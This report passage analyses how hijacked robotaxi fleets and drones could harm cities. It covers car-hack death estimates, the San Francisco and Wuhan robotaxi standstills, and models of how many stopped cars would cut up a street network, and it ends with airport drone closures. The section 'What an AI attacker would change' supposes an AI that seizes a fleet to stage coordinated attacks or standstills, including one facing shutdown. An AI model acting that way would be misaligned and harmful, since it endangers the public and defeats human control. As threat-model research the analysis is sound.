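An older and better-known estimate is that a mass car hack would kill about 3,000 people, roughly as many as the attacks of 11 September 2001. It comes from *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report by Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group that worked with anonymous car-industry engineers. The report covers internet-connected cars with human drivers, not driverless ones.

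In this scenario, the attacker spends weeks or months infecting cars with malicious software, which activates at 4 p.m. Pacific time on a weekday. That is when the number of vehicles on American roads peaks at about 19 million, or 7 percent of the total. The software disables brakes and airbags. Consumer Watchdog assumes that 80 percent of vulnerable cars are infected and that 80 percent of the infected cars on the road crash. It then applies the usual American rate of one death per 200 accidents:

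0.8 × 0.07 × 0.8 ÷ 200 ≈ 1 death per 4,500 vulnerable cars

For 3 million cars, about one year's American sales by a large manufacturer, this gives roughly 670 deaths. Consumer Watchdog reaches 3,000 by raising the rate to one death per 1,000 affected cars, arguing that disabled airbags, deliberate manipulation of the vehicles and overwhelmed emergency services would make the crashes deadlier than usual. These are sensible reasons to expect more deaths, but the report does not calculate how many more, so more than three quarters of its total is based on judgement.

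The original rate could be too low or too high. Crashes without brakes may be worse than average, but rush-hour traffic in cities is often slow. Drivers could also steer away from danger or use the parking brake. Consumer Watchdog also had a cause to promote, since it wanted manufacturers to fit a 50-cent switch that would let owners disconnect their cars from the internet.

Some of the assumptions fit robotaxis better than the ordinary cars they were made for. One company controls the software on a whole fleet, and nearly half of Waymo's cars may be driving at a typical moment, compared with 7 percent of ordinary cars. A robotaxi also has no driver to steer it away from a collision. But Waymo has 4,488 cars, not 3 million, and disabling airbags does little when a car is empty.

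The two estimates are easier to compare as deaths per moving car. Ikeda (2019), in *Connected Cars*, summarises the Consumer Watchdog scenario as more than 250,000 infected cars on the road, over 130,000 injuries and 3,000 deaths. That is about 12 deaths for every 1,000 moving cars. At the same rate, Waymo's entire fleet would kill about 54 people if every car were driving.

At the average death rates for ramming attacks, 1,000 cars would kill 700 to 4,000 people, roughly 60 to 330 times as many as in Consumer Watchdog's scenario. The cars in that scenario kill fewer people because they crash into whatever is ahead of them, while a ramming driver aims at people. An intruder who could only disable a robotaxi's brakes would be far less dangerous than one who could steer it towards people.

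### What an AI attacker would change

Human attackers run a serious risk of dying. Across the 324 attacks in the Mineta database, 96 of the 350 attackers died, or about 27 percent. Jenkins and Butterworth compare this with the 29 percent risk faced by British infantrymen in the trenches of the First World War. Most surviving attackers can expect a long prison sentence.

The researchers think attackers' risk of being killed helps explain why ramming attacks have not multiplied as airline hijackings once did. They counted 28 hijackings worldwide in 1968 and 84 in 1969, and no hijackers died in either year. In 1972, police and others killed about 18 percent of hijackers, and the number of hijackings then fell steeply. American airports also began screening every passenger in January 1973, so fear of death was probably only part of the reason for the decline.

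An AI that controlled a car remotely would not risk being killed or arrested as a driver would, although police could still shoot at the empty robotaxi. But an attack would reveal the AI's existence and its access to the fleet, and people would then try to find it and shut it down. That might deter an AI that wanted to remain hidden, but it might not deter one that was about to be shut down anyway.

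Historical data suggest that attackers who accept death are more dangerous. In Jenkins and Butterworth's 2019 study, confirmed or possible suicide attackers carried out 17 percent of attacks but caused 44 percent of deaths. They killed nearly seven people per attack, about four times the average for other attackers. But accepting death may not itself explain the difference, because people willing to die may also plan more carefully or choose larger vehicles.

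Attackers used rented vehicles in only 7 percent of ramming attacks in developed countries, but those attacks caused more than 60 percent of the deaths (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025, *Is It Time to Think Seriously About Vehicle Ramming Attacks?*). Renting a vehicle indicates planning and gives the attacker access to a lorry or large van. An AI could match the planning, but a robotaxi fleet would give it only cars and small vans.

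Coordination would be the biggest difference between attacks by human drivers and attacks by an AI controlling driverless cars. The researchers attribute most ramming attacks to mentally disturbed people, and many of these drivers act alone and on impulse. Attacks do occur in clusters, apparently because one driver copies another, but they are usually days or weeks apart, which gives police time to respond and cities time to put up barriers. An AI could start hundreds of attacks within the same minute and avoid sending cars to streets that its other cars had already blocked.

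A robotaxi cannot continue an attack once it is stuck or wrecked, but some human drivers get out and continue with a knife or gun. The study finds that such attacks kill more people. In September 2025, for example, a man drove a pickup into a church in Grand Blanc, Michigan, then reportedly opened fire and set the building alight. At least four people died. Better planning by an AI would not make a robotaxi heavier or help it through a barrier that stops a two-tonne car.

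In 2025 two US House Republicans, Carlos Gimenez and Mark Green, introduced the Vehicular Terrorism Prevention and Mitigation Act. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to study vehicle attacks, including the possible misuse of autonomous cars and driver-assistance systems, and to identify countermeasures.

The first attack would be by far the most dangerous, because afterwards the attacker would have fewer working cars and people would stop trusting empty ones. Cities would also cancel public events, close streets and park heavy vehicles across the approaches to crowded places. People adapted similarly on 11 September 2001, when hijackers flew three airliners into buildings but passengers on a fourth learned of the earlier attacks by phone and fought back. The hijackers had relied on passengers expecting to survive if they cooperated, and this stopped working little more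 than an hour after the first impact.

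## Robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

A fleet of robotaxis can also do harm by standing still. Many robotaxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco on the evening of 20 December 2025, and in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Nobody has reported an attack in either case. The two events are the closest real examples of what could happen if someone took over a fleet and could stop the cars but not steer them.

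### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the power company's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went out across the affected districts.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced this precaution when its fleet was small, but in a large blackout many cars send requests at once.

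Such a queue can grow quickly. If cars send 20 requests a minute and the staff can answer 15, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to reach an employee. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has declined to say how many remote employees it has for each car.

The timeline below combines a filing by Waymo (2026) with the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services, received both in early 2026.

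| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| about 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| about 5 p.m. | Requests for remote help rise far above their usual level |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
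| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time that day |
| next afternoon | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, while the two fire crews lost less time. At the substation, firefighters had to move the car themselves so that more engines could get in. At the second fire, near Grant Avenue, the first crew had arrived within four minutes, but the stalled car held up another unit that was coming to help. A dispatcher who had called Waymo about that car was still on hold ten minutes later.

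Waymo runs a hotline for such cases, but it was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, five calls to the hotline totalling 38 minutes had also brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

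After suspending the service, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, so the streets did not clear at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the company should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the software did roughly what its designers intended but the company could not help so many cars at once.

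Waymo has since added an alert for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should help in another blackout, but not if staff lose contact with the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights.

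### How many cars stalled

San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA, said in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled". That figure is almost certainly a count of stops rather than cars. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 "stoppage events" and 829 cars that drove in the blackout area at any time between noon and 11 p.m., or nearly two stops per car. Nine months later, the company still had only a little over 1,200 cars in the whole Bay Area.

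California's regulator defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says its total also includes cars that were stuck in traffic or waiting behind another vehicle. Over 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo or the emergency services had to retrieve the other cars by hand. SFCTA counted 63 of these, some of which had already parked out of the way. The number of different cars that stalled is therefore probably between 63 and 829.

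At two minutes each, the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours. Spread evenly over the 11 hours, that is about five stalled cars at any moment. The true figure must have been higher, especially in the early evening, but Waymo has not said how long the stops lasted. At first it also withheld the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a hearing on 9 January at which Waymo's representative called the information a trade secret. Waymo released the totals three weeks later.

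SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, far fewer than the 1,593 stops but up from six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports involved more than one car. In seven cases, stalled Waymos blocked the city's buses or trams, once for 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures far too low, because its staff were too busy to record everything.

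Emergency operators took 3,978 calls that day, about 40 percent more than average, and the large majority did not involve driverless cars. The fire department's calls rose by 58 percent as people got stuck in lifts and alarms went off. Waymo's cars made an existing emergency worse that evening, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

### The failure in Wuhan

The robotaxis in Wuhan stopped without a blackout. According to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), cars from Apollo Go, the search company Baidu's robotaxi service, began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways at 8:57 p.m. Some stood in the fast lane with their hazard lights flashing, and other vehicles rear-ended several of them.

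A traffic police officer said that 100 or more robotaxis had stopped in Wuhan, in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A commentary on the Chinese portal Ifeng (2026) puts the number at 80 to 100. Police said that nobody was hurt and that passengers could open the doors. But passengers on an elevated road would have had to step out into fast traffic, so some stayed in their seats and phoned the police.

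One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that his trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls. After half an hour, a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue". Apollo Go later offered him two free rides and two vouchers worth about $6 in total. Police and company staff got passengers out of the cars one by one and towed the cars away. The last passengers were out by the early hours of the morning.

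The only official explanation is the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". In September 2026, the Chinese news site FintecDaily (2026) reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what had failed or what it had repaired. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with the company's central computers, since a fault in the driving software would be less likely to stop so many at once. Ifeng's commentary presents the same theory as fact, but neither Baidu nor the government has confirmed it.

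### Why a safety stop blocks the road

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over when something goes wrong, so engineers design it to enter a stable state, nearly always a stop, when it cannot or should not continue its trip. They call this state the minimal risk condition. Depending on the design and the fault, the car may pull over to the roadside or stop in its lane.

Braking in the lane is the easiest maneuver for a faulty car. Pulling over means crossing other lanes, which is risky if the sensors or computers are unreliable, and an elevated road may have nowhere to pull over. A stopped car can't run anyone down, but moving traffic can hit it from behind. A two-tonne car travelling at 80 km/h has as much kinetic energy as 0.12 kg of TNT releases, enough to kill the people in either vehicle. Luckily, the rear-end collisions in Wuhan injured nobody.

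The designers weigh the risk to one car and the traffic around it. Other drivers can usually get past a single stopped robotaxi, but when a hundred stop for the same reason, they also block the tow trucks and staff coming to fetch them. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking each other, so clearing the street could mean moving the cars in a particular order. Remote staff who deal with each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

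Zhu thinks the cars in Wuhan should have pulled over to the roadside. At least one of them apparently could have, because Lu's car left the main carriageway once the emergency call system responded. Most of the San Francisco cars, by contrast, were still working and were waiting for permission to go.

For an attacker, a standstill is much easier to cause than a ramming attack. To ram pedestrians, the attacker would have to override the software that brakes for people, whereas a standstill uses safety features the cars already have. Waymo might even cause a standstill itself if it discovered an intruder in its system, because the obvious response would be to stop every car wherever it was.

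China's planned rules would make cars less dependent on their operators. Ifeng's commentary describes a draft mandatory standard, finished in June 2026, that requires a self-driving system to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote help using its own computers. That should prevent another stoppage like the one in Wuhan. It could also make a hijacked fleet harder to stop, because the cars would be designed to keep driving safely after an attacker cut off the operator. A car avoids both dangers if, after dealing with the immediate problem, it parks at the kerb and stays there until its operator contacts it.

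### China's halt to new permits

The Chinese government reacted much more strongly than California did. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes a meeting in April at which three national agencies told cities to review the safety of their robotaxis. The authorities also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to other cities.

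Existing services outside Wuhan continued. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said they were operating normally, but the freeze affected their plans for growth. Their shares fell by about 2 percent on the day of the report, and Baidu's by as much as 3.9 percent. China had frozen permits for several months before, in late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work.

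The review ended in late June, and The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that some cities were gradually granting permits again. One of the first permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. By October the carmaker Xpeng had a permit to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

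Baidu waited longer to resume service in Wuhan, its largest fully driverless operation. It had to take hundreds of cars off the streets, and passengers could not order rides again until about the beginning of August, four months after the failure. FintecDaily then found the service only in outlying districts, away from the busiest roads. In one district, the app accepted orders but no car came.

Lawmakers have also started to decide who is responsible when a driverless car breaks the rules. On 25 August 2026, China's legislature began considering a revision of the road traffic law with a chapter on self-driving cars. According to Science and Technology Daily (2026), the draft would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the self-driving system is on. A company that thinks the system had nothing to do with a violation would have to prove it.

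### How many stopped cars would break up a city

The cars that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan slowed traffic, but people could still get across town. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) calculated how many disabled cars it would take to split Manhattan's streets into disconnected sections.

They first simulated a three-lane road. After 100 simulated seconds, they froze a random share of the cars and let the others try to get round them. All traffic stopped in about 85 percent of the runs. That percentage is of little use for predicting the effect of a real attack, because the runs covered every share of disabled cars up to 100 percent. They also found, more usefully, that the outcome depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre and hardly at all on how many other cars were on the road.

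An ordinary jam builds up gradually as cars queue to pass an obstacle. Here, disabled cars closed the road at once if they happened to stand close enough together across all the lanes. Physicists study such connected barriers in percolation theory.

The formula is easiest to follow for two lanes. Suppose that one car stops in each lane, at random places along a road of length L. A third car can weave between them only if their centres are at least a distance s apart. Vivek and colleagues allow 7 metres per car, bumper gap included, and set s at twice that, or 14 metres. The chance that the two cars are too close together to let anyone through is

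q = 1 − (1 − s/L)²

On a road 1 km long, q is 2.8 percent. Now suppose that ρ cars stop per kilometre in each lane, so that each lane holds n = ρL of them. There are N = n² ways to pick one stopped car from each lane, and any such pair might block the road. The chance that at least one pair does is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With six stopped cars in each lane, there are 36 pairs and P is 64 percent. Vivek and colleagues report about 60 percent. Six cars per kilometre is less than 5 percent of the number in bumper-to-bumper traffic.

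For a road with k lanes, every neighbouring pair of lanes has to be blocked, so q becomes qᵏ⁻¹ and N becomes nᵏ. The formula treats the pairs as independent, though they aren't quite, because each car belongs to several pairs. It still matched the simulations almost perfectly, and it also matched a test that used recorded positions of real drivers on an American road.

The table applies the formula to three kinds of road. The last column is for a road about as long as a short city block.

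| Stopped cars per km per lane | Two lanes, 1 km | Three lanes, 1 km | Two lanes, 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% | 10% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% | 40% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 70% |

The often-quoted 60 percent therefore applies to a long road without side streets. A 100-metre block with the same density of stopped cars has only about a 10 percent chance of being blocked.

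Next, Vivek and colleagues randomly marked each street on a map of Manhattan as open or blocked, with the probability of a blockage based on its length and number of lanes. They counted the junctions in the largest group of streets that drivers could still travel between, and in the second largest. With fewer than about 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small groups were cut off, and people at nearly every junction could still reach a hospital or be reached by a fire engine. At about 13, the second-largest group was comparable in size to the largest. This density is the percolation threshold, at which the network breaks into disconnected parts. Above 20, almost every road was blocked.

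The threshold is plausible. Mathematicians have proved that a very large square grid breaks into disconnected pieces when half of its links fail at random. At 13 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, the formula gives a short block a 40 percent chance of being blocked and a 250-metre block about a 70 percent chance. Manhattan has many blocks of both kinds.

With fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars in total, more than 95 percent of Manhattan's streets stayed open and the city remained connected. Blocked roads could still cluster by chance, and in one run 2,500 cars blocked over 70 percent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

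### Real fleets against the threshold

No robotaxi fleet comes close to the threshold. Manhattan has roughly 800 km of streets. If they average two lanes, reaching 13 cars per kilometre per lane would take about 21,000 cars, nearly five times Waymo's American fleet and slightly more than the company hopes to have nationwide by the end of 2027. If Waymo moved all its current cars to Manhattan and stopped them there, the density would be just under three cars per kilometre per lane.

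The density was lower still in San Francisco. The city has about 3,400 km of traffic lanes, a third of which would have been in the blackout area. Even if all 829 Waymos had stopped there at once, there would have been 0.7 per kilometre of lane. Under the formula, a two-lane block would then have had less than a 1 percent chance of being closed. In Wuhan, Apollo Go's service area covered 3,000 square kilometres, so 100 stopped cars amounted to one for every 30 square kilometres.

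Both cities nevertheless had serious delays, including one of 40 minutes for an ambulance in San Francisco. The threshold marks the point at which a city's road network becomes disconnected, but traffic can be badly disrupted well below it. When Vivek and colleagues simulated a Manhattan-like grid with fewer stopped cars than the threshold, traffic slowed as queues formed behind them.

Ordinary connected cars could cause more disruption than robotaxis because there are so many more of them. Vivek and colleagues estimated that General Motors, Ford, Toyota and Honda each made about a tenth of the vehicles registered in New York State. Disabling one company's cars at rush hour would have more than a 40 percent chance of splitting Manhattan's streets into disconnected areas, and disabling two companies' cars would make this almost certain. These estimates assume that all of a company's cars are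 connected and vulnerable, which was far from true in 2019 but is becoming more realistic. The researchers suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks. With 20 networks, each holding 5 percent of the connected cars, a break-in at any one of them would have less than a 10 percent chance of splitting the city.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation describes the first moments after the cars stop. It leaves out tow trucks and any drivers or police officers who push cars aside, so it can't show how long a blockage lasts. It also checks only whether an open route exists. Thousands of drivers would switch to the few open streets and jam them, so an open route might take hours to drive.

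The formula also gives every single-lane street a 100 percent chance of being blocked once any car in the city stops, even if that car is on a different street. This overstates the damage when few cars have stopped.

Vivek and colleagues also ignore junctions, which makes their model too optimistic. They reason that cars stopping at random would block only about one junction in all of Manhattan. In San Francisco, the cars stopped at junctions rather than at random, because the traffic lights there were dark, and a car in the middle of a junction can hold up traffic on two streets.

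An attacker would also choose where to stop. On a three-lane road, 18 cars placed at random along a kilometre have a 15 percent chance of closing it, but three cars side by side are certain to. In February 2022, protesters used lorries and cars to shut the Ambassador Bridge between Canada and Detroit for nearly a week. An attacker with a few hundred robotaxis could therefore cause far more disruption than the Manhattan threshold suggests, provided he could steer them to the right places before traffic jammed.

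### How long a standstill lasts and who bears it

Both standstills ended within hours. The Wuhan passengers were out by early morning, and Waymo was carrying riders again the next afternoon. The 2022 protesters held their bridge much longer because people stayed with the vehicles and the police had to negotiate with them or arrest them, whereas tow trucks can remove empty robotaxis without resistance.

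A deliberate standstill would probably last longer than an accidental one. In San Francisco more than 96 percent of the stops ended without anyone touching the car, but an attacker who kept control of the cars could prevent that. Firefighters can sometimes drive a stalled Waymo away, but only after the company releases it to them, which it might be unable to do during an attack. If crews had to tow all 829 cars, and the city could find 50 tow trucks that each cleared two cars an hour, the job would take a little over eight hours. Congestion could double that, but a second or third day of blocked streets seems unlikely unless the attacker had more cars to send.

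Even an eight-hour standstill is dangerous, most of all for people who already have an emergency, such as those who need an ambulance. A second disaster on the same day would add to their number. Koopman asked what would have happened if an earthquake had caused the San Francisco outage. Fires did much of the damage after the city's 1906 earthquake, and stopped robotaxis could block both fire engines and people trying to leave. SFMTA has asked the state to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and rehearse them with the city.

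Most other people affected lost time. Bus passengers, drivers and the robotaxis' own riders had to wait. One ride-hailing driver, Joseph Augusto, told the California regulator that he had been stuck in heavy rain behind a Waymo with nobody in it to talk to. Dispatchers lost time they needed for emergency calls, and firefighters had to move a private company's cars.

The companies' losses depended mostly on the regulator. Waymo lost less than a day of business in most of San Francisco. Baidu lost four months of service in its most important city, and its competitors lost about three months of permits because of a fault in Baidu's cars.

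## Airports closed by small drones

A drone near a runway can stop flights without hitting anything. Airports have repeatedly closed for hours after reports of one or two drones, and police often could not prove that any drone was there.

### Gatwick in December 2018

Shortly after 9 p.m. on 19 December 2018, a security officer at a bus stop reported two drones at Gatwick Airport, near London. Gatwick closed its only runway at once. Six more reports came within half an hour, five of them from police officers. The next day the airport prepared several times to reopen, but each time somebody reported another drone. Flights resumed at about 6 a.m. on 21 December, roughly 33 hours after the first report, and stopped again for nearly an hour that evening.

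Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights just before Christmas, affecting around 140,000 passengers. EasyJet, the largest airline at Gatwick, put its losses at £15 million, and a commonly quoted estimate for all airlines is £50 million.

The police spent £800,000 on the investigation and never found a culprit. They arrested a local couple who flew drones as a hobby, released them without charge and later paid them £200,000. Officers judged 115 of the 170 reported sightings credible, but nobody gave them a photograph or video of a drone. Within days, a senior detective said there might never have been one. His chief constable disagreed, though he accepted that some of the later reports may have been of a police drone. In 2020 the journalist Samira Shackle suggested that people had started to see a threat in ordinary things they would not have noticed before.

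### The closures of autumn 2025

On the evening of 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for nearly four hours after reports of two or three large drones, and airlines cancelled more than 100 flights. Oslo's airport closed the same night after a separate sighting. Danish police thought a skilled pilot was showing off, according to Associated Press' *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025), and officials decided that shooting at the drones would be too dangerous. The prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the incident the most serious attack so far on the country's critical infrastructure. Over the next few days, Aalborg Airport closed twice and Billund once.

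The police became much less certain over the following months. In June 2026 they closed the Copenhagen case without a suspect and could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had flown there (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*). The broadcaster TV 2 surveyed Denmark's 12 police districts, and none of the eight that had reached a conclusion could establish that illegal drones had been in the air (B.T.'s *Medie*, 2026).

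The Danish armed forces are more confident about their own bases. *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), by Denmark's defence command (Forsvarskommandoen), reviews nearly 200 reports from military units between 22 September and 6 October. It concludes from soldiers' observations and technical data that several were of drones, while others could have been of something like a glider. Reports became more frequent as the armed forces put more people on watch. Until 29 September, units filed them under the heading "drone incident" even when nobody had verified a drone. On 26 September, soldiers at an air base tried jamming and a shotgun, but nobody found a crashed drone afterwards. Two days later, soldiers at a training area fired 43 shots at an object they took for a drone.

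The largest disruption in Germany was in Munich, where the airport closed on the evenings of 2 and 3 October. The Insider's *Disruptions from unidentified drones cost German aviation industry close to €160 million* counts 81 cancelled flights and 46 delayed or rescheduled. Berlin's airport stopped flights for almost two hours at the end of October. In Belgium, drone sightings near two airports led to shutdowns on 6 and 10 November, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response*.

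The evidence for most of these incidents is thin, although many people suspected Russia. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 sightings in 11 countries from August to November 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). Only four involved confirmed Russian drones, all of them in Poland, Romania or Moldova. For 40 others there was no visual, radar or debris evidence of a drone, and at least 14 turned out to be things like aircraft, ships or stars. A small drone can leave without a trace, so missing evidence doesn't rule one out, and nobody knows how many of the closures involved a real drone.

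The German Aerospace Center (DLR) examined 226 drone incidents reported at German airports in 2025. According to idowa's *Drohnen verursachen Millionenkosten an deutschen Flughäfen* (2026), 116 of them led to full or partial closures and cost air traffic an estimated €60 million, or up to €160 million with cancellations and knock-on delays. In 2024, 118 incidents caused about half a million euros in damage, so the number of incidents roughly doubled while the cost rose more than a hundredfold. DLR attributes this to costs jumping when an incident is long or repeated, and large incidents at hubs such as Munich and Frankfurt caused 70 percent of the diversions.

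### More closures in 2026, and one bomb

Drone sightings have kept closing airports in 2026, some for minutes and others for hours. Reagan National, in Washington, stopped flights for about 20 minutes on 16 September after two pilots saw a drone over the active runway (Cooper, *Flights briefly paused at DC airport as unauthorized drone appears over runway*, 2026). Málaga suspended landings for about 50 minutes in August (Miranda, *Malaga Airport diverts several flights due to unidentified drone*, 2026). Luxembourg's only airport closed for several hours on 18 September (Meduza, *Luxembourg’s only airport halted flights for hours after ‘unauthorized drones’ were detected*, 2026), and Berlin's airport paused operations briefly five days later (idowa, *Drohnen-Alarm am BER*, 2026). The latest long closure, at Cologne Bonn on 27 November, lasted about two and a half hours. Airways Magazine's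 *Drone Sighting Halts Flights at Cologne Bonn Airport* cites a count of 32 diverted flights, 17 of them carrying cargo.

The case at Leipzig/Halle, a large German cargo airport, was more serious. On the evening of 4 August, a drone carrying explosives turned up on the tarmac near a Ukrainian cargo plane (ABC7 Chicago's *Drone with explosive device found near Ukrainian plane at German airport* (2026)). Police removed the detonator and the airport reopened (ABC News' *German airport resumes operations after drone with explosive device found* (2026)). Three weeks later, Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised findings soon (Abendzeitung's *Merz* (2026)). Somebody had armed the drone beforehand, so it resembles the weapons used in Ukraine more than a captured delivery drone, but the case still gives airports good reason to take later sightings seriously.

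### What a drone does to an aircraft

ASSURE, the university group that tested how badly drones injure people, has also studied collisions with aircraft. *Impacts Of Airborne Drone-Manned Aircraft Collisions Detailed In Study For FAA* (2018) describes well over 100 scenarios, using models of quadcopters weighing 1.2 and 1.8 kg and winged drones weighing 1.8 and 3.6 kg. The structural damage ranged from none to a drone breaking through the airframe.

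Drones did more damage than birds of the same size because their motors and batteries are hard and solid. The researchers therefore consider bird-strike standards for aircraft unsuitable for drones, according to Mississippi State University's *ASSURE Researchers have a Good Week* (2017). Even so, a collision on approach is unlikely to bring down a commercial airliner, according to Aviation Week's *FAA-Funded Drone Collision Study Could Widen*. The risk to engines is less clear. ASSURE's *UAS Airborne Collision Severity Evaluation* describes the group's engine work as a start, to be followed by studies of engines more like those on airliners.

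The few recorded strikes fit these findings. In October 2017, a drone hit the wing of a Beechcraft King Air 100, a small propeller aircraft, in Canada (Fuller, 2017, *Drone Strike Hazards Confirmed in New Manned-Unmanned Study*). The aircraft landed safely. In January 2025, a small camera drone made a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. That aircraft also landed safely but was out of service for several days during a major fire. On the night of the Leipzig bomb, a DHL cargo plane hit an unknown object in flight and had minor damage, according to *Leipzig Airport closed after drone carrying explosive device found* (Corry, 2026).

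Delivery drones can be much heavier than any of the drones in the ASSURE study. In a collision, most of the energy comes from the speed of the airliner, so the drone's mass matters more than how fast it flies. If an airliner approaching at 72 metres per second (260 km/h) hits a hovering 1.2 kg quadcopter, the energy relative to the airliner is

E = ½ × 1.2 × 72² ≈ 3,100 joules

The figure for a 37.7 kg Amazon MK30 is about 98,000 joules, roughly 30 times as much and five times the drone's own kinetic energy at top speed. The MK30 is also ten times as heavy as the largest drone in the study, so the study's reassuring conclusion about airliners may not apply to it.

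### Why a report is enough

The usual explanation for the closures is that the loss of one airliner would be so terrible that no delay is worth the risk. A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the answer. Dividing DLR's higher estimate by the 116 closures gives an average cost of about €1.4 million. Suppose that losing an airliner with 180 people aboard would cost €600 million, counting the aircraft and the sort of money value that governments put on a life. Closing the airport then saves money on average only if staying open would carry a risk of more than

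p = 1.4 ÷ 600 ≈ 0.0023

or about 1 in 430, of losing an aircraft. A single hobby drone almost certainly poses a much smaller risk, since it would have to hit an airliner by chance and would probably not destroy it.

Airports close anyway, partly because aviation aims for far greater safety than this calculation requires. Airliner designers must make catastrophic failure of any one system rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. The people in charge also don't know whether a reported object is a toy, a bomb or a star. They would take the blame if they kept the runway open and an aircraft crashed, while airlines and passengers bear most of the cost of a closure.

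Identifying a reported object can take hours. Many airports have bought counter-drone equipment, but the vast majority can only detect drones, according to The Star's *Explainer-Drone incursions* (2025). Bullets, missiles or lasers fired at a drone could hit an aircraft or something on the ground. In a question printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklung von Systemen zur systematischen Drohnendetektion* (2026), members of the German parliament cited reports that detection near airports had often relied on pilots or staff seeing a drone. A closure that starts with an eyewitness report is hard to end because nobody can show that the drone has gone.

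Airports close out of caution, so the harm depends very little on a drone's payload. One unarmed MK30 near a runway could close an airport, and false reports of drones could have the same effect. A captured fleet could also threaten many airports at once. When Munich closed, flights diverted to Nuremberg and Stuttgart, but if all the airports in a region closed together, aircraft would have to go much farther.

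### How long the caution would last

Gatwick's 33-hour closure remains exceptional, and most later closures ended the same night. A captured fleet could not keep an airport closed for longer than that by flying, because the 20 drones at a typical Amazon hub have a little over four hours of normal flying time between them before they need to recharge. Fear can keep an airport closed after the drones have gone, as it did at Gatwick, but an airport that knew the fleet was on the ground would have less reason to stay closed.

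Britain extended its no-drone zone around airports from 1 km to about 5 km in 2019, and Gatwick installed an anti-drone system that November. Germany's government proposed letting the police shoot drones down. Denmark's armed forces are building a network of microphones, radio sensors and cameras to detect drones, with jammers and interceptor drones to stop them.

A wider no-drone zone would do little to deter a hijacker, and it doesn't stop every hobbyist. Munich enlarged its zone to 6 km for the 2026 Oktoberfest, but several people flew drones there anyway and twice caused brief restrictions, according to *Erweiterte Drohnenverbotszone vielfach missachtet* (2026). Better sensors should help more, because they can show that a reported drone is a star or a distant aircraft. But they could also cause closures by detecting drones that would otherwise go unnoticed. Britain's pilots' union expected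 the new equipment at Gatwick to detect any returning drone and the airport to close again.

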